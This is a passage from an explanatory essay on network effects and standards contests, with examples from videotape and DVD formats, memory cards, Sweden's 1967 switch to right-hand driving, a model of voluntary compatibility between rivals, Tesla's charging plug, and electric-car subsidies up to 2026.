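A rival that competes on merit alone has to be good enough to outweigh all the benefits of the old standard's network. DVD players had less to make up for. Few films were available on DVD at first, and early players could not record television programmes. But many households rented most of their films and owned few tapes, and they could keep their VHS recorder to play those tapes and to record. A DVD player was worth buying if its better picture justified its price, and prices fell quickly.

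A leader can also lose its head start when a new generation of machines arrives, if its new machine cannot play the old films or games. Console makers face this regularly, and Nintendo and Sony have each won some generations. A leader can avoid starting again by making its new machine play the old discs, as Blu-ray players do with DVDs.

Streaming needed no dedicated machine, because people could watch films on computers they already owned. Kemerer, Liu and Smith recount in *Strategies for Tomorrow's 'Winners-Take-Some' Digital Goods Markets* (2013) that Netflix began by renting out DVDs by post and at one time sent out about two million a day on average. By the end of 2011 it had 23 million streaming subscribers.

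### Converters and the use of several formats

A converter helps a challenger most when it is cheap and loses little quality. Neither was true of analogue recordings. Copying a vinyl record to tape took time and made it sound worse, and a machine that handled both VHS and Betamax tapes would have cost nearly twice as much as an ordinary recorder. The same was true of a player for both Blu-ray and HD DVD. Buying two machines would have cost about as much as buying a combined one, and most households chose one format instead. One-way compatibility can even hurt the newcomer, as it may have hurt DIVX.

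Digital files are much cheaper to convert, and Kemerer and colleagues argue that this lets several standards survive. Their main example is the flash memory card, which stores photographs in a digital camera. Six kinds shared the market between January 2003 and August 2006, with no obvious trend towards a single winner: CompactFlash, Secure Digital, Memory Stick, SmartMedia, xD-Picture and MultiMediaCard. An inexpensive reader could copy photographs from any of them to a computer, so people with unusual cards could still share pictures with everyone else.

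Image formats on the web have coexisted in a similar way. In April 2012, 72 per cent of the top million websites used JPG images, 67 per cent used GIF and 56 per cent PNG. Many sites used more than one, since browsers can display them all. PNG's share had risen by almost five percentage points in five months.

The memory-card figures are good evidence that converters can delay tipping, but they cover less than four years. Secure Digital later became the usual card in consumer cameras, and Sony, the sponsor of Memory Stick, began selling Secure Digital cards in 2010. A card reader lets people copy photographs from different kinds of card, but a camera's slot accepts only certain cards. Camera makers and shops therefore had reason to favour the most common kind, which may also have been cheaper to make.

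A standard's sponsor can also block conversion. For some years Apple sold songs with copy protection that tied them to its iPod players. Kemerer and colleagues expect such barriers to be short-lived, because users find ways around them and publishers don't want to depend on one powerful distributor.

### Payment and compulsion

A sponsor can pay early users to put up with a small network if it can recover the money from later users and outlast the incumbent's response. The subsidy needed grows with the incumbent's lead, as it did for Sony in Park's simulations.

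A few large users may be able to agree to switch together, as the railways of the American South did when they converted their track. Millions of drivers cannot negotiate with one another, so only a government can set the date for them to switch.

Sweden drove on the left until 1967, although its neighbours drove on the right and most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left. No driver could gain by changing sides alone, and a gradual change would have been lethal. Parliament voted for the switch in 1963. Early on Sunday 3 September 1967, the authorities kept most traffic off the roads. The remaining vehicles stopped at ten to five, moved to the right and drove on at five o'clock.

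A compulsory switch works if everyone knows the date, the authorities can enforce it, and the benefit exceeds the cost of conversion. The last condition is hard to check. In a 1955 referendum, about 83 per cent of Swedish voters had opposed the switch to driving on the right. They may have undervalued easier travel across the border, or correctly judged that the change was not worth the trouble to them. Delay would have made the switch more expensive, since the number of cars and road signs was growing.

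### When rivals choose to be compatible

Firms can also prevent a market from tipping by making their products compatible. In *Avoiding market dominance*, Chen, Doraszelski and Harrington (2009) ask when two rivals would do this voluntarily and whether the arrangement would last.

In their model, one new customer arrives in each period, and each firm may lose an existing one. The firms first decide whether to propose compatibility, which takes effect only if both want it, and then set their prices. The customer buys from one of them or buys nothing. A product's network adds

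θ × (number of users) / 15

to its value, up to a maximum of θ, which measures the strength of the network effect. If the products are fully compatible, each firm's customers benefit from the users of both.

Suppose θ is 3 and the firms have 9 and 6 users. If their products are incompatible, the networks are worth 1.8 and 1.2 to a new customer. If they are compatible, each is worth 3. The larger firm gives up an advantage of 0.6, but its product becomes worth 1.2 more, which attracts people who would otherwise have bought nothing. Suppose instead that the firms have 14 and 1 users. Compatibility would raise the value of the larger firm's network only from 2.8 to 3 and eliminate its advantage of 2.6, so the larger firm will refuse.

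Two firms of similar size choose compatibility because they gain more from a larger market than they lose to each other. If every customer had to buy from one of the two firms, compatibility could not enlarge the market, and the larger firm would never agree to it.

Customers come and go at random, so one firm eventually gets ahead by chance. If the gap becomes large enough, the leader makes its product incompatible. The smaller firm has a strong reason to prevent this, so it cuts its price as the gap widens. In one version of the model, where production costs nothing, a firm with 4 users charges 1.3 when its rival has 9 users and 1.0 when its rival has 10. When the rival reaches 11 and ends compatibility, the smaller firm pays customers 0.1 to take its product. These cuts usually close the gap, and the leader then agrees to compatibility again.

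Whether this works depends on how quickly customers leave. The turnover rate in the table is roughly the chance that a customer leaves in a given period.

| Strength of network effect (θ) | Turnover rate | Most likely numbers of users, if compatibility is impossible | Most likely numbers, if firms can choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 3 and 11 | 8 and 8 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 2 and 16 | 2 and 16 |
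| 3 | 0.07 | 1 and 15 | 8 and 8 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0 and 15 | 0 and 15 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0 and 15 | 6 and 6 |

When users stay for a long time, a lead is so valuable that the firms fight for it at the start, sometimes selling below cost. The loser then gives up, because catching up would take too many periods of low prices. When turnover is higher, a lead fades sooner and is less worth fighting for. At a turnover rate of 0.14, raising the strength of the network effect, θ, from 1 to 4 increases the share of time the products are compatible from 68 to 83 per cent, because the smaller firm cuts its prices more deeply to preserve compatibility.

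In this model, compulsory compatibility can leave customers worse off because it removes the reason for those price cuts. When network effects are modest, customers do better if the firms can choose whether their products are compatible. When network effects are strong, customers may even prefer a ban on compatibility, because the firms then compete fiercely for dominance.

The model would have predicted poorly in 1976, when Sony and JVC both had few users but failed to agree on a common videotape format. It assumes that firms can change compatibility at no cost and that a common standard favours neither firm. But Sony had already tooled up its factory for Betamax, and accepting VHS would have meant abandoning its own design. Customers in the model also ignore the future, whereas expectations probably helped to decide the videotape contest.

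### Charging plugs for electric cars

A recent contest over electric-car charging plugs in North America combined several of these routes. Tesla's cars had their own plug, while most other American and European carmakers shared a larger one, the Combined Charging System (CCS). In November 2022 Tesla published its design, now known as the North American Charging Standard (NACS), and invited other companies to use it.

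Tesla's plug was already more common than CCS. According to Tesla's *Opening the North American Charging System* (2022), cars with Tesla's plug outnumbered CCS cars two to one, and Tesla had 60 per cent more fast chargers (Superchargers) than all the CCS networks combined. CCS was the established standard among carmakers, though not among drivers, and after 2022 the carmakers decided to switch to Tesla's plug.

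Publishing the design of Tesla's plug was not enough to persuade other carmakers to adopt it. At the end of 2022, the only other car company planning to use it was Aptera, which had not yet sold a car. Ford announced on 25 May 2023 that it would adopt the plug, and General Motors followed on 8 June. By late December, CleanTechnica (2023) listed 22 companies, including Tesla, that used the plug or planned to.

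Ford and General Motors' agreements with Tesla gave their customers access to about 12,000 Superchargers from early 2024, as Fortune (2023) reported. Michigan Public's *Tesla won the plug war* (2024) explains that those drivers had previously relied on smaller networks with a reputation for broken equipment, and that worry about charging on long journeys was one of the main reasons people did not buy electric cars. Tesla's plug is about half the size of the CCS one, but carmakers had known that for years without adopting it. Their timing suggests that they wanted access to the chargers more than the plug's design.

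Adapters made the change much easier. About 1.5 million electric cars from other makers were on American roads in 2024, and a plastic adapter about five inches long let many of them use a Supercharger. So owners did not have to replace their cars, and carmakers could announce the new plug two years before they were ready to build it in. Ford and Rivian gave their customers an adapter free, while General Motors charged more than $200.

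Carmakers had also been reluctant to depend on a competitor's technology. In December 2023 SAE International, an engineers' association that sets standards for the industry, reduced that dependence by publishing a technical specification, J3400, that allowed any supplier to make the plug.

Electrek's *US EV fast charging has entered 'Charging 2.0'* (2026) reports that nearly every new electric car sold in the United States now has Tesla's plug built in. Chargers are switching to it more slowly. *One of America's Biggest EV Charging Networks Is Betting Big On NACS* (Dnistran, 2026) gives federal counts for January, and *US EV fast-charging network grew to 77,776 ports in Q2* (Alvarez, 2026) gives later figures from the data company Paren. A port is a place where one car can charge.

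| US public fast-charging ports | Tesla's plug | CCS |
|---|---|---|
| All ports, January 2026 | 38,086 | 31,119 |
| Ports outside Tesla's network, mid-2026 | 8% | Nearly 75% |
| New ports outside Tesla's network, April to June 2026 | 22.9% | 70.8% |

In January, Tesla owned about 95 per cent of the ports with its plug. The plug's share of new ports on other networks has more than doubled in a year, but CCS is still three times as common there. By the middle of 2026, a little over half of all American fast-charging ports had Tesla's plug.

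Charging companies have good reasons not to drop CCS quickly. Most existing cars from makers other than Tesla still have it, and the head of ChargePoint, one of the larger networks, guessed in 2024 that these cars would stay on the road for eight to fifteen years. Federal rules also require a permanently attached CCS connector on every fast-charging port built with federal road funds, according to *SAE J3400 Charging Connector*, a 2024 US government guide. The port may have Tesla's connector as well. The rule protects existing owners without preventing the change, but it requires some equipment that new cars will not need.

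Chen and colleagues' model suggests that a firm as far ahead as Tesla would refuse compatibility. But the model excludes payments between firms, and Tesla earns money each time another brand's driver uses a Supercharger. Opening some of its stations also made it eligible for federal subsidies. Tesla may have expected these gains to outweigh losing an advantage in car sales. Its position still gives it some power over prices, and Lewis (2026) reports in *Tesla still leads US fast-charger growth* that charges for drivers without a Tesla membership rose by 15 per cent in a year.

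### Subsidies and the choice between electric and petrol cars

Arthur warned that a small subsidy will do nothing for a technology that has fallen far behind, while a large one can shift the whole market to it. In his 1989 article, he added that a government may not know which young technology has the most potential, so it could shift the market to the wrong one. Electric cars are a good test of the first warning because many countries have subsidised them and several have recently stopped.

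Adoption of electric cars could reinforce itself in at least two ways. More cars make charging stations more profitable, and more stations make the cars more useful. Larger production may also make batteries cheaper. Zhou and Li (2018), in *Technology Adoption and Critical Mass*, examined the first feedback in American metropolitan areas. They found that more than half faced a critical-mass problem, in which a market that stayed too small would fall back to no adoption. Subsidies aimed at those areas would have been much more effective than the same support spread evenly.

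If adoption of electric cars has become self-sustaining, sales should hold up when support ends. The International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) reports several cases in which they did not. Its figures for electric cars include plug-in hybrids, which can also run on petrol.

| Country | Change in support | Electric-car sales afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Discount removed | Fell by 70% in 2024, then stabilised |
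| Canada | Rebate of up to C$5,000 ended in early 2025 | Fell by more than 30% in 2025 |
| United States | Tax credits ended after September 2025 | Fourth quarter 45% lower than a year earlier |
| Türkiye | Tax on some battery-electric models raised from 10% to 25% by July 2025 | Dipped for a few months, then recovered by December |

Part of the American fall occurred because people had rushed to buy before the deadline. That can hardly explain why electric cars still had only 5.37 per cent of the market in the 2026 figures cited by HERE Technologies (2026), nearly three percentage points less than in 2025. The Canadian fall also had causes other than the end of the rebate. In Europe, sales stagnated in 2024 and rose by more than 30 per cent in 2025, when stricter limits on carbon dioxide emissions took effect.

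These cases also fit poorly with the first half of Arthur's warning. A rebate of C$5,000 is small compared with the price of a car, yet sales seem to have risen while it was available and fallen when it was not, as they would in a market with weak feedback. A driver can charge an electric car at home whatever the neighbours drive, so one person's choice depends much less on everyone else's than on Arthur's island.

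Falling car sales have so far not caused a general retreat by charging companies in America. Kothari (2026), in *America Now Has More Than 80,000 Public Fast Charging Ports*, reports that charging companies added 12 per cent fewer ports between July and September 2026 than a year earlier, as car sales cooled. But Tesla's network accounted for nearly all of that decline, and the other companies together added about as many ports as before.

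The best evidence for self-sustaining adoption comes from China, where electric cars made up almost 55 per cent of car sales in 2025. According to the IEA, 70 per cent of the battery-electric cars sold there that year cost less than the average conventional car. Buyers who traded in an old car received 20,000 yuan towards an electric car or 15,000 towards a conventional one, so the scheme favoured electric cars by only about $700. The IEA expects Chinese electric car sales to stagnate in 2026 because the whole car market is weak, but it expects their share to rise above 60 per cent (*Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets*, 2026).

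Low Chinese prices have also helped adoption in other countries. Electric-car sales in developing economies outside China grew by about 80 per cent in 2025, and 60 per cent of those cars came from China. In Thailand, electric cars have cost about the same as petrol cars for two years. The experience that Chinese factories gained from earlier sales is useful wherever the next car is sold, so this feedback does not depend on local charging stations, and one country cannot reverse it by ending its own subsidies.

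Current prices may not last, however. Intense competition has squeezed Chinese manufacturers' profits, and by mid-2026 more than a million exported electric cars were still unsold. Higher petrol prices, an outside influence, also make it harder to tell whether positive feedback is driving sales. World sales of electric cars fell by 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier. In the second quarter, after war in the Middle East had made petrol more expensive, sales reached record levels in 50 countries. The IEA now expects electric cars to make up 29 per cent of world car sales in 2026, up from 25 per cent in 2025.

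Battery-electric cars are further from dominance than these percentages imply. They made up 65 per cent of electric-car sales in 2025, or about 16 per cent of all new cars. Even in China they were probably under 40 per cent of new cars. Most other electric cars were plug-in hybrids, whose owners can use both charging stations and petrol stations. These drivers can try the new technology without giving up the old one, as households did when they kept a VHS recorder beside a DVD player, but they also help to keep petrol stations open.

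Norway is the clearest example of what large and lasting support can do. About 97 per cent of its new cars in 2025 were electric, nearly all of them battery-electric, and more than a third of all cars on its roads were electric. The government began to reduce the purchase-tax exemption for battery-electric cars in 2026 and plans to end it in 2028. This will show whether Norwegian buyers still need the exemption.
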